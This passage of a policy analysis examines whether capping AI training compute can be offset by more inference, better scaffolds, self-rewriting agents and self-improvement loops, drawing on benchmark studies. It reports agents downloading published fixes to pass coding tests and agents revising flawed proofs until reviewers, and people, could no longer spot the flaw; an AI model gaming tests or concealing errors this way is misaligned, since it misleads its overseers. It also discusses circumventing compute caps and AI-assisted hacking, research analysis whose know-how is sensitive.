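The estimate has more important weaknesses than this discrepancy. The token counts cover a whole benchmark run. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so if the models answered each one once, the estimate compares about 560 tokens per question with about 8,100. That is an increase from a short answer to a fairly ordinary piece of reasoning, much smaller than the 10,000-fold increase in Ord's argument.

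The plateau also comes from comparing different models. The band with the highest token use contains the models that happen to write most, and some of those may be inefficient rather than close to a limit. A score out of 100 also has to flatten eventually. To find one model's own plateau, a researcher would have to test it with larger and larger token budgets on problems hard enough to leave room for improvement.

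The models in each group also came out at different times. A newer model has usually had better data and training methods, and may have learned from a larger model whose compute isn't counted in its own total. The gap between the 10^24 and 10^25 groups therefore reflects more than training compute, and could overstate or understate its effect. Ruiloba Portilla lists the small amount of data as his main limitation, and says his analysis leaves out repeated sampling with filtering. That omission is serious for a regulator, because Villalobos and Atkinson found that sampling with a reliable checker let inference replace the most training.

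The compute used per token also depends on the size of the model. If developers increase model size and training data in equal proportion, a model with ten times the training compute has about three times the parameters and uses about three times as much compute per token. A smaller model that generates 14 times as many tokens as the larger one would then need only about 4.5 times as much inference compute, so the trade-off between training and inference may favour inference more when inference is measured in FLOP rather than tokens.

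His cleanest evidence is a comparison of gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two open-weights models that OpenAI released on the same day. The larger one was trained with nine times as much compute, 4.9×10^24 FLOP against 5.5×10^23, so MIRI's limit of 10^24 falls between them. The larger model scored higher on every benchmark at every token budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it gained about five times as much as the smaller one for the same proportional increase in tokens, but the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, which tests customer-service agents.

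The larger model's advantage per token tended to be greatest on the harder benchmarks. This suggests that, for a model under a cap, inference replaces training less effectively on harder tasks, whereas Ruiloba Portilla writes that it does so most effectively on harder, longer ones. If the smaller model gains less from each extra token on the hardest tasks, more tokens will not close the gap. His slopes are based on only two reasoning settings per model, so the factor of five could easily change with more data.

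Extending these exchange rates to a thousandfold difference in training compute gives a wide range. If 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference replace one of training, the capped model needs 10^4.2, or about 16,000, times the inference. The 14.4-fold ratio of the printed token counts gives about 3,000 times, and Villalobos and Atkinson's range for ordinary tasks gives 1,000 to a million times. All these figures assume that the model doesn't plateau first.

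### Larger budgets on hard tasks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has run the kind of experiment missing from Ruiloba Portilla's data. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic up to 30 million tokens per attempt. When a model's working grew too long, the software replaced the earlier part with a summary. Models could revise and resubmit their answers. In half of the attempts they learned whether each answer was right, and in the other half they received only an acknowledgement.

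| Benchmark | Token budget, usual and extended | Gain in points | Gain from resubmitting, without feedback | Gain from resubmitting, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 9.3 | 25.2 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 5.3 | 7.5 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a computer's command line) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 8.4 | 12.4 |
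| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 12.7 | 15.7 |

The gains in software look small largely because evaluators already use large budgets there, so the comparison starts from a high baseline. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. HealthBench is a better example of a real plateau, since its score hardly moved when the budget rose more than 600-fold. The FrontierMath result is less certain than it looks, because the test used only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

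Even the scores for attempts without feedback depended partly on an answer key, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any submitted answer was right, although the model didn't know which one. When they counted only the first or the last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. In a small pilot, having another language model choose among the answers recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

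On hacking tasks, where a program can check whether an attack has worked, the gains continued much further. AISI found that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the leading models' 80% time horizon from about 2 hours to 14. This horizon is the length of task, measured in a skilled person's working time, that a model completes four times out of five. A fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first, because the tokens an agent needs rise roughly as human time to the power of 0.7 to 1.0. A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs five to ten times the tokens.

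In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, using 100 million tokens instead of 10 million improved results by up to 59%, and AISI saw no plateau. The operator needed no technical skill to get this improvement. Over the 18 months to February 2026, better models raised the average number of steps completed with 10 million tokens from 1.7 to 9.8, almost a sixfold increase. Ten times the inference compute therefore improved results far less than 18 months of progress in the models did, and only part of that progress came from more training compute.

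Newer models also make better use of large budgets. For one recent model, the same increase from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the time horizon from about 40 minutes to 4 hours, a smaller gain in hours than at the frontier. In the network attack, McFadyen and colleagues found that the oldest of the five models they compared stopped improving within the tested range because it lacked the ability to go further. A halt that froze training would therefore probably also limit how much people could gain from inference. It is hard to say how severe the limit would be for a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, since AISI's results come from leading commercial models.

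### Unsolved maths problems

FrontierMath Erdős tests inference under nearly ideal conditions. The mathematician Thomas Bloom picked 68 conjectures from the hundreds of open questions left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, choosing difficult and interesting ones that were still unsolved in August 2026. The AI has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, and a program checks the proof. If the conjecture has been translated into Lean correctly, a wrong proof has almost no chance of passing, which nearly eliminates the problem of imperfect checkers.

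In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each of 68 conjectures, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two. The other four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, solved none. Because Astra's prices were not yet public, its attempts ran to about $550 before stopping. It found a third solution at $405, which did not count because it was over the $300 limit.

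Further attempts with larger budgets and varied set-ups brought Astra's total to five. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists how often each one succeeded:

| Problem | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
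| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Repeated attempts helped on Problems 548 and 571, as the pass@k formula predicts, since a single try could easily have missed either solution. But Astra also made 172 attempts at 56 other conjectures without solving any. If all those attempts had the same chance of success, it was probably below 2%. The benchmark run cost about $20,000 for two solutions, and all the attempts together cost over $220,000 for five. Some of that money went on problems Astra had already solved, so these figures don't cleanly measure the effect of extra spending.

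These totals also show that counting only successes is misleading. The cheapest successful attempts at each of the five problems cost about $1,600 in total, less than a hundredth of what Epoch AI spent to get them. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, OpenAI gave a similar figure for ten other maths results from Astra, roughly $2,000 for the tokens in the successful solutions. Zvi points out in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that a fair price would include the failed attempts and part of the cost of developing the model.

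By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) page listed 17 of the problems as solved by anyone, many of them in OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. Astra's 172 failures therefore understate what AI could do with these problems, but they suggest that spending a few hundred dollars more per attempt would not have been enough for that model in that set-up.

### Who could pay?

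An individual could pay many of these sums. Bowley's *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* reports from AISI's data that the best 100-million-token run of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on the simulated network attack completed 22 of the 32 steps, cost about $80 and took around ten hours. A small firm could afford $300 on a valuable maths or software problem, and a university department or a criminal group could find $20,000. A search on the scale of Epoch AI's $220,000 one would need the budget of a company, a government or a well-funded laboratory.

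The hardware need not be large either. The 16-chip cluster that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored could process 100 million tokens with DeepSeek-V3 in about 75 minutes, if it ran many attempts in parallel at a tenth of its peak speed.

Ord's thousandfold jump looks affordable for a single question. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP on about 20 tokens per parameter has 91 billion parameters. It takes about 1.8×10^14 FLOP to write a 1,000-token answer, and 16,000 times as much is 2.9×10^18. On an H100 at a tenth of its peak speed, that takes about eight hours and costs around $16 at $2 an hour. For short questions, then, the obstacle is the plateau rather than the price. But a task that already takes an agent 10 million tokens would need 160 billion, which would cost about $128,000 at the price implied by the Opus run.

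Time also limits longer jobs. If a model normally reasons for one minute, 16,000 times as much reasoning takes 11 days when the steps must run in sequence. Running attempts in parallel avoids the wait but requires a way to pick the right answer.

Training compute is used once, but extra inference compute is used again for every answer. A training run of 10^27 FLOP uses as much compute as about 340 million of those amplified short answers, so a group with a few thousand important questions would use far less compute by relying on inference, while a company serving the public would soon be better off with the larger model. (Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* adds that the price of a given level of capability falls quickly, as a later section discusses.) Ord makes the same point by considering how many copies of a model can run at once. Amodei has estimated that the chips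 used to train a leading model can afterwards run millions of copies of it. If each copy needed 16,000 times more compute, the chips could run only about 60 copies for every million they could run before. That would greatly slow the spread of a new ability through the economy, but 60 copies might be enough for someone who needs only a few dangerous problems solved.

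## How much do scaffolds and tools add?

Developers could keep improving scaffolds and tools under any of the training caps compared earlier. Published comparisons differ on how much scaffolds matter. In some, the same model scores at least 30 points higher with one scaffold than with another, while in others, changing the scaffold affects the score no more than repeating the run does.

### One software task, step by step

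Suppose an online shop's software charges customers twice if they press the payment button twice, and a developer asks an agent to fix it.

1. The scaffold sends the model the goal, some instructions and a list of tools, such as a command line and a file editor.
2. The model replies with a tool call, for example a command that searches the code for the payment function.
3. The scaffold runs the command and adds the output to the conversation, which the model reads on its next turn.
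4. The model edits the code. It also records in a notes file that the web page works properly and the fault is probably on the server.
5. It runs the shop's tests. One fails, because the new code also blocks a customer who really wants to order twice.
6. The model reads the error, changes its fix and runs the tests again. When they pass, it reports that it has finished, and some scaffolds then prompt it to check the original request once more.

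The model stores nothing between calls, so the scaffold must resend the earlier conversation each time. If every step adds 2,000 tokens, the model processes 100,000 tokens on the fiftieth call and about 2.5 million over all 50 calls. Providers charge less for text they have stored from an earlier call, but the conversation can still become too long for the model to process at once. Some scaffolds then drop the oldest part, while others replace it with a summary, a step developers call compaction.

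### Tools

Tools supply what a model can't reliably produce by itself, such as exact calculations or current information. Epoch AI points to OpenAI's o3, which scores much higher when it has tools, without any extra training compute. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from a Google system built on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Given a research problem about geometric tilings, the system turned the core of the problem into a logic puzzle and ran a standard solver on it. Gemini 3.1 Pro on its own attempted a purely theoretical solution, which was far harder.

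Adding more tools doesn't always help. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a case where cutting an agent's tools from 15 to two raised its success rate from 80% to 100%. A tool can also raise a score by letting the agent look up the answer. In *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), Liu and Han first tested coding agents with web access, and the agents downloaded the published fix in 71% of the trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked web access.

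### Managing context

The clearest evidence on context comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games with no instructions. Players score higher the fewer actions they need compared with people. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examines why its GPT-5.6 Sol model had done badly. The benchmark's official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time from only its past moves and some brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

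When OpenAI kept Sol's reasoning and turned on compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens.

In September 2026 ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmark, tested GPT-6 Astra both ways. Its Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. Its Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores and total costs on games that are not public:

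| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |

The widely quoted scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different effort settings, but the gap is about as large at maximum effort. Extra inference can't explain the gap, because the better runs cost less. On the games that Astra solved under both harnesses, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens.

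Whether this counts as a gain from scaffolding is debatable. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning available, so the Standard harness removes something they have learned to rely on. The Provider Adapter mostly restores normal working conditions, which a developer can do only once. The model also mattered a great deal, since OpenAI's score on the Standard harness rose from 7.8% with Sol to 62.7% with Astra. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which credits the new model with the effect of the new harness.

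Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims a similar jump for Anthropic's Opus 5, from 30.16% to 99.95%. Strands makes the harness and ran the test itself, and the two scores may come from different sets of games.

### Several copies and more inference

Some scaffolds run many copies of a model, or several different models, on one problem. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system for an earlier set of ARC puzzles, in which the solver works out from a few examples how one coloured grid turns into another. For each puzzle, the system collects up to 29 candidate solutions from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Some candidates come from text, some from pictures of the grids and some from programs the models write. Three copies of GPT-5.2 then read all the reasoning and choose two final answers.

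In ARC Prize's own test, Land's system scored 72.9% at $38.99 a puzzle, while GPT-5.2 alone scored 52.9% at $1.90. The system scored 20 points higher at about 20 times the cost, though failed requests to OpenAI's service probably inflated its cost. When Land ran the system himself on the public puzzles, it scored 76.1% at $19.69 a puzzle.

Most of that result seems to come from making many varied attempts. On the public set, the system solved 128 of 167 test items. By Land's figures, a simple vote among the candidates would have solved 120. Having judges read the reasoning added seven, and letting them combine partial solutions added one. The system also uses models from three companies, so its lead over GPT-5.2 doesn't come only from adding software around one model.

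In Google's AI co-mathematician, a coordinating agent splits a problem into parallel lines of work and hands these to other agents, which search the literature, write code or attempt proofs. Reviewer agents return any argument in which they find errors. In Epoch AI's test on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, the system solved 23 of 48 problems (48%), which was a record in May 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored 19%.

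The two tests gave the model very different resources. Epoch AI's usual set-up for Gemini provides a Python interpreter and a hard token limit. The co-mathematician had its own tools, up to 48 hours per problem and no token limit. Google did not publish a price, though Zheng and colleagues say the system probably costs more to run than those tested before it. Nobody has tested plain Gemini with the same budget, so we cannot tell how much of the 29-point gain came from organising the agents and how much from letting them work longer.

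Having agents check each other also causes new failures. Zheng and colleagues saw agents revise a flawed proof until the reviewing agent could no longer find the flaw, which also made it harder for people to find. In other reviews, the agents never reached agreement, and their reasoning got worse with each round.

### Large gaps between scaffolds

To isolate a scaffold's effect, researchers run the same model in several scaffolds. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this for five models on three benchmarks in *Finding the Right Fit*. On Terminal-Bench 4, a set of hard command-line tasks, Claude Opus 5 solved 57% in a scaffold called OpenHands and 30% in a simpler one called PI. GPT-6 Astra did better in PI, solving 60% there and 49% in OpenHands. Claude's gap is 17 of the 63 tasks, which is more than chance is likely to produce.

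Other comparisons have found gaps of this size:

- *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* cites results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which runs models in more than one scaffold. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in a software-engineering scaffold and 34% in a general-purpose one.
- *Mingbird* (2026) reports that a study by Starace, who fixed the analysis plan in advance, found differences of up to 28 points on GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks.
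- Gundlach, Brown and colleagues used HAL data on 18 models and found that switching scaffold could sometimes cut the cost of a given accuracy by a factor of about 100. They compare this with two years of falling prices. Their baseline is HAL's general-purpose scaffold, so the factor partly reflects how inefficient that one scaffold is on certain tests.

Li and colleagues read the agents' runs to find what caused the differences. In the runs they coded in detail, the models started 180 of 192 responses to a failure. Whether the scaffold reported the failure to the model in a usable form mattered more. PI sets no default time limit on commands, and 34 runs hung on a final command that never finished. OpenHands stops an agent that repeats the same failing action. This ended 55 runs, 48 of them with Kimi K3, which kept sending an incomplete edit command.

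Gaps like these are better evidence of faults in particular pairings of model and scaffold than of how much a good scaffold can improve a model's performance. The connection to the benchmark can also be at fault. Liu and Han cite a comparison in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a complete one.

### Comparisons that find little difference

METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, tested whether commercial products beat its own simple scaffolds. In ReAct, the model takes an action, reads the result and repeats. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice, several propose actions and several more rate those actions before any is run. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares ReAct with Claude Code for Opus 4.5, and Triframe with OpenAI's Codex for GPT-5.

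Neither Claude Code nor Codex was significantly better than the scaffold METR compared it with. When METR resampled its results many times, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. METR suspected that Claude Code needed more tokens and raised its limit from 8 million to 32 million, but the result barely changed. The products might still do better in normal use, where a person checks on the work, whereas METR's agents had to finish alone.

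Liu and Han tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and the much simpler mini-SWE-agent, which provides only a command line. They also reran the same model in the same harness, a control that most comparisons lack. On 45 hard software tasks, changing the harness altered the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same share as rerunning the model in the same harness. On a larger set, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points across four models.

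There were exceptions. With one Qwen model, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds. The lower scores coincided with replies being cut off at the output limit, which OpenCode does not continue. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent on the hard tasks. Costs varied more than scores, by up to three or four times for one model.

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, saw the same pattern in a smaller test of two models. Success rates differed by 0 to 8 points between harnesses, while tokens per solved task differed 40-fold. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) compared each model's associated harness with a neutral one on 570 cases. DeepSeek scored 4.4 points higher with its associated harness, and GLM scored 6.8 points lower. Claude, GPT and Qwen showed no clear difference. Liu and Han also cite a study of 35 consecutive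 releases of one harness, which found no significant gain when the model was held fixed, even though token use nearly doubled.

These results fit with the large gaps if most of the benefit comes from a few basics: a command line, readable error messages, time limits and a sensible way to handle long histories. A scaffold that lacks one of them can do great damage. Once they are all in place, further engineering adds little on software tasks. (Land's system and the co-mathematician went further, but they also used a lot more inference.)

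On software tasks, better models have added more than better scaffolds. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that the mini-SWE-agent scaffold scored 52.8% on the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 76.8% with Opus 4.5.

### Do stronger models need scaffolds less?

A scaffold's advantage can disappear when developers train the next model to do the same job unaided. Land expects this to happen to his own system. Between his submission in December 2025 and the publication of his results, new models narrowed the gap at a fraction of the cost. When ARC Prize gave Astra a place to run code, it wrote its own maze solvers, planners and game models, which an engineer might otherwise have built into the scaffold. Li and colleagues cite a benchmark study that found weaker models more sensitive to the choice of harness.

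In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue that the most elaborate scaffolds can give increasing returns as models improve, because a strong model can coordinate many steps and tools that a weak one could not. They accept that basic tools give diminishing returns. They use "systems gain" for capability improvements from enhancements made after pretraining and standard post-training, such as tools, prompt strategies and teams of agents. Most of the team works at Google DeepMind, and the rest work at the Centre for the Governance of AI.

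Goemans and colleagues offer examples as evidence. One is Big Sleep, a Google system that gives a language model a code browser and a debugger. They call it the first such agent to find a software flaw unknown to the software's makers. Another is the hacking system that a Chinese state-sponsored group built around Claude Code in 2025. These examples show that strong models can do dangerous things inside complex scaffolds. To show increasing returns, Goemans and colleagues would need to test a weak and a strong model in both a simple and a complex scaffold and find that the strong model gained more from the complex one.

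Li and colleagues' results come close to that test, although they did not rank their four general harnesses by complexity. On Terminal-Bench 4 the scores were:

| Model | Lowest score | Highest score | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 57.1% | 27.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.2% | 60.3% | 11.1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 31.7% | 42.9% | 11.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 11.1% | 28.6% | 17.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.2% | 9.5% | 6.3 |

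In points, one of the two strongest models gained the most from the right harness and the weakest gained the least, which supports Goemans. But the weakest model's score tripled, the largest proportional gain. The two strongest models also responded differently to harness complexity, with Astra getting its best score in the lean PI and Claude its worst. On TUA-Bench, an easier test on which every model scored above 50%, the choice of harness changed Kimi's score by 14 points and Astra's by only 5.

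Comparing successive versions of one model is no more conclusive. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested whether agents followed banking conduct rules. The harness made a significant difference for DeepSeek V4 Flash but no significant difference for its successor, V4.1 Flash. On Liu and Han's hard coding tasks, the harness mattered more for V4.1 Flash, which passed between 20 and 27 tasks depending on the harness, than for V4 Flash, which passed between 19 and 23. Whether a newer model gains less from a scaffold appears to depend on the task, and the evidence so far is too thin to support either view as a general rule.

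Training can also make a model dependent on one scaffold. Liu and Han cite work in which models fine-tuned on examples from one scaffold lost up to 29 points in another. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that companies such as Anthropic gain from developing a model and its scaffold together, though they say they cannot establish this from their data.

Developers train models to do work that scaffolds used to do, as Cursor did when it trained its model inside a copy of its own product. If a training-run cap blocks that training, a good scaffold stays useful for longer because no new model makes it redundant. If Goemans and colleagues are right about complex systems, a cap that limits models' capabilities also limits what those models can do with even the best scaffolds.

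### Programs that rewrite their own scaffold

The Darwin Gödel Machine automates scaffold engineering. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, began with a simple coding agent that had a command line and a file editor. The program keeps an archive of agents and repeats a cycle:

1. It picks an agent from the archive, favouring high scorers that have produced few successors so far.
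2. That agent studies the logs of its own test results and proposes a new feature, such as a better editing tool or a step in which it reviews its work.
3. The agent adds the feature to its own code.
4. The program tests the new version on coding tasks. It archives the version if it still runs and can still edit code, even if its score has fallen, because a weak version may lead to a better one later.

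After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of coding tasks in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The underlying models' weights never changed. Two restricted versions of the program did worse, one in which the agent making the changes did not improve and one without the archive.

The starting score was low because Zhang and colleagues chose a bare agent. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* reports that a scaffold designed by people scored 49.0% on the same benchmark with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model that the Darwin Gödel Machine used there. The search therefore roughly matched the human-designed scaffold. Later models have scored far higher in the plain mini-SWE-agent.

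Zhang and colleagues report that the features their program found also helped with other models, benchmarks and programming tasks. That would make one search useful to many people, since software is easy to copy. But the harness comparisons give some reason for caution, because a design that suits one model can make another perform worse.

Searching this way takes a lot of inference, though the program reduces this by testing each new agent on 10 tasks before giving it more. Suppose it tests 80 agents on 100 tasks each, and every task takes a million tokens. With a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, the search would use roughly 6×10^20 FLOP. Even a training run of that size would use about a seventeenth of the compute at which MIRI's monitoring begins.

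*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes several related programs. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how productive all of an agent's descendants are. Live-SWE-agent rewrites its tools while it works on a task, so it needs no search beforehand. In principle, such a program could also edit the code that trains its underlying model. Zhang and colleagues left that for future work because training a model takes a lot of compute.

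## Can a model's own output keep improving it?

The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote the software around a model without changing the model's weights. A developer could also train a model on the best answers it has produced with extra inference compute. The improved model might then produce still better answers, which could be used for another round of training. If this kept working, the model could improve with each round without a larger pretraining run.

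### How the loop works

Researchers call this method iterated distillation and amplification. Each round has three steps:

1. The developer gives the model a set of problems and spends more inference compute on them than usual, for example by sampling many answers or letting the model reason for longer. This is the amplification.
2. A program, a person or a model checks the answers, and the developer keeps the good ones.
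3. The developer trains the same model on the answers it kept, so that the model can reach that quality with less inference. This is the distillation.

Here the model learns from an amplified version of itself, whereas training on a stronger model's outputs passes on abilities the stronger model already has.

A model can keep improving by training on its own correct answers only if learning from them helps it solve harder problems. Suppose a model solves easy problems 20% of the time and hard ones 1% of the time. With 16 attempts at each problem, it will find at least one right answer to 97% of the easy problems and 15% of the hard ones. If training on those answers raises its success rate on hard problems to 5%, the next 16 attempts will solve 56% of them, which gives the developer nearly four times as many hard examples to train on. If the rate stays at 1%, the second round will solve no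 more hard problems than the first, and progress on them will stall.

### AlphaGo Zero

The best-known success is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. As Ord describes it, the program began as a neural network with random weights. For any board position, the network estimated which moves a skilled player would choose and who was likely to win. Two copies played 25,000 games against each other, helped by a search program that called the network thousands of times to explore possible continuations. The search found better moves than the network produced alone. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the search's moves and the results of the games, and used the stronger network for the next 25,000 games.

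AlphaGo Zero went through about 1,160 of these rounds in 40 days. It overtook the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol within 36 hours. Its Elo rating levelled off at 5,185, compared with 3,739 for that earlier version and the low 3,000s for the best human players.

Without search, the final network had a rating of 3,055. Training had brought the network itself to a professional level, but more than 2,000 points of the program's rating still depended on inference compute at every move. According to Forethought, progress stopped when the network could no longer get meaningfully better at predicting the results of its own search.

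Go suits this method unusually well. The rules determine the winner, so a computer can score every game correctly with almost no computation. Practice also stays at the right difficulty, because each improvement gives the network a stronger opponent. A language model's answers can be checked this reliably and easily only on some tasks, such as formal proofs. Training one this way also requires a supply of new problems that are neither too easy nor too hard.

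### Ord's second argument

In the argument about thresholds covered earlier, Ord said that users could make up for less training by running a model for longer. Ord also argues that developers could use the extra inference during training. They would take a model like GPT-4o, have it reason at length to produce better answers, train it to give equally good answers without the reasoning, and repeat. Each round might take much less time than the gap between major pretraining runs, and the final model could be very capable even with an ordinary amount of inference compute.

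Developers could instead pretrain a new base model on the amplified answers. A training-run cap would limit this, because it would still require a large pretraining run. The loop is harder to cap because it adds small amounts of training to existing weights.

Ord is unsure whether the loop would work for language models. The gains might level off quickly, each round might need a larger model, or the engineering might take years. The loop might also work only in fields such as maths and programming. In October 2025 he wrote that nobody had yet seen an AI company use the method successfully on a language model.

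DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned from its own scored attempts, and this clearly worked. But it learned to use more inference compute, while distillation should let a model use less, so whether R1-Zero counts as distillation depends on how strictly one defines the method.

R1 is a closer match, because DeepSeek fine-tuned the same base model on R1-Zero's output before applying reinforcement learning again. After this second round, R1 scored less than two points above R1-Zero on the AIME maths competition. But DeepSeek mainly wanted R1 to be more readable and useful, so this is a weak test of what repeated rounds could add.

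Ruiloba Portilla looked for signs of the loop in public data on many models. He found that developers increasingly train models that are smaller, and on more text, than would make the best use of their training compute. Relative to the compute-optimal size, models shrink by about 42% a year, which makes it cheaper to generate text with them. The cost of reaching a given score on Artificial Analysis's general index also fell by a median factor of 73 a year. A different average that excludes one outlying group of models gives a factor of 27.

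He concludes that the preconditions for the loop are in place, although the loop can't be observed directly in the data. Both trends also have an ordinary commercial explanation, since companies want models that are cheap to serve. Low generation costs make the loop affordable, but they are not evidence that a model improves by training on its own output.

### Models that invent their own problems

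People wrote or collected the problems used to train R1-Zero. In self-play, one copy of a language model invents problems and another tries to solve them. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes several systems that start with no human-written tasks. In R-Zero, a "challenger" learns to pose problems at the edge of what the "solver" can do, and both improve together. Agent0 extends this to agents that use tools.

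These systems differ in how they check answers. Absolute Zero invents programming tasks and checks answers by running the code. R-Zero treats the most common answer among the solver's attempts as correct. On hard problems, most attempts may share a mistake, and training on the majority answer then rewards that mistake and makes it more common in the next round.

*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) reviews these systems and reports that they improve rapidly at first, then become unstable and collapse after a few rounds. This happens because the copy that invents problems drifts towards trivial or unsolvable ones. The solver learns nothing from either kind, since all its attempts get the same score. The paper also reports that most of the systems plateau early and need careful tuning of their rewards. AlphaGo Zero, by comparison, kept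 going for more than a thousand rounds.

An older method, SPIN, trains a model against its own previous version, with human-written answers as the target. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* notes that SPIN provably converges to the distribution of its training data. Extra rounds therefore bring the model closer to the human examples but cannot take it beyond them.

Improving the tasks a model invents can help a lot. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) applies self-play to long tasks in simulated environments, including AppWorld, a set of workflows across several apps. It uses no human-written training tasks or demonstrations, and a program checks the solver's work against a reference state of the environment. On one measure, the solver scored 4.8% when the partner that writes its tasks wrote each one in one go, and 24.7% when the partner interacted with the environment. Adding subtasks raised the score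 to 42.9%. These figures compare different designs, so they are weak evidence of how many further rounds would help.

In *Perturb, Repair, Verify* (2026), a model that handles both images and text trains in three roles, introducing errors into image captions, repairing them, and judging the results. Two averages of scores on outside benchmarks rose by 3.63 and 2.26 points over training. The repairing role eventually became good enough to exhaust the available kinds of error, so further progress may require a wider range of them.

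The judging role also had to improve, as results fell by 1.73 and 1.22 points when the researchers froze it. But a judge that learns can reinforce the model's mistakes about what is in a picture if it shares the model's weights.

### Can a model check itself?

Self-play research has concentrated on subjects where a program can check the answers. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) surveyed the field and found few studies of other subjects. Creative writing and scientific hypotheses are much harder to evaluate because a judge must weigh several subjective qualities.

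A model can grade its own work if checking an answer is easier than producing one. According to *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), whether it is easier depends on the problem and the models involved. Models tend to favour their own outputs, and asking them to correct themselves without outside feedback can make their answers worse.

When a model trains on its own output, the wrong answers that a checker accepts become training data. Their share grows as the problems get harder, so the checker has to improve along with the model.

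*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that training a model to give better answers did not make it correspondingly better at judging them, even on the same task. However, models trained only to judge their own solutions became about as good at solving problems as models trained to solve them, and one 7-billion-parameter model needed only about a quarter as many tokens. A developer could use this method to make a model better at checking its work while also shortening its reasoning, although the experiment doesn't establish that the gain repeats over many rounds.

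Some researchers try to do without a separate checker. *G-Zero* (2026) applies self-play to open-ended writing, but warns that repeated training on unfiltered output risks model collapse, a progressive loss of quality and variety. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* describes a related problem in which long conversations between copies of a model drift towards the same few themes whatever the starting topic. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) finds limits to self-improvement without outside supervision, and recommends comparing self-trained models with ones trained on human-labelled data.

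### Which part of the loop would a cap count?

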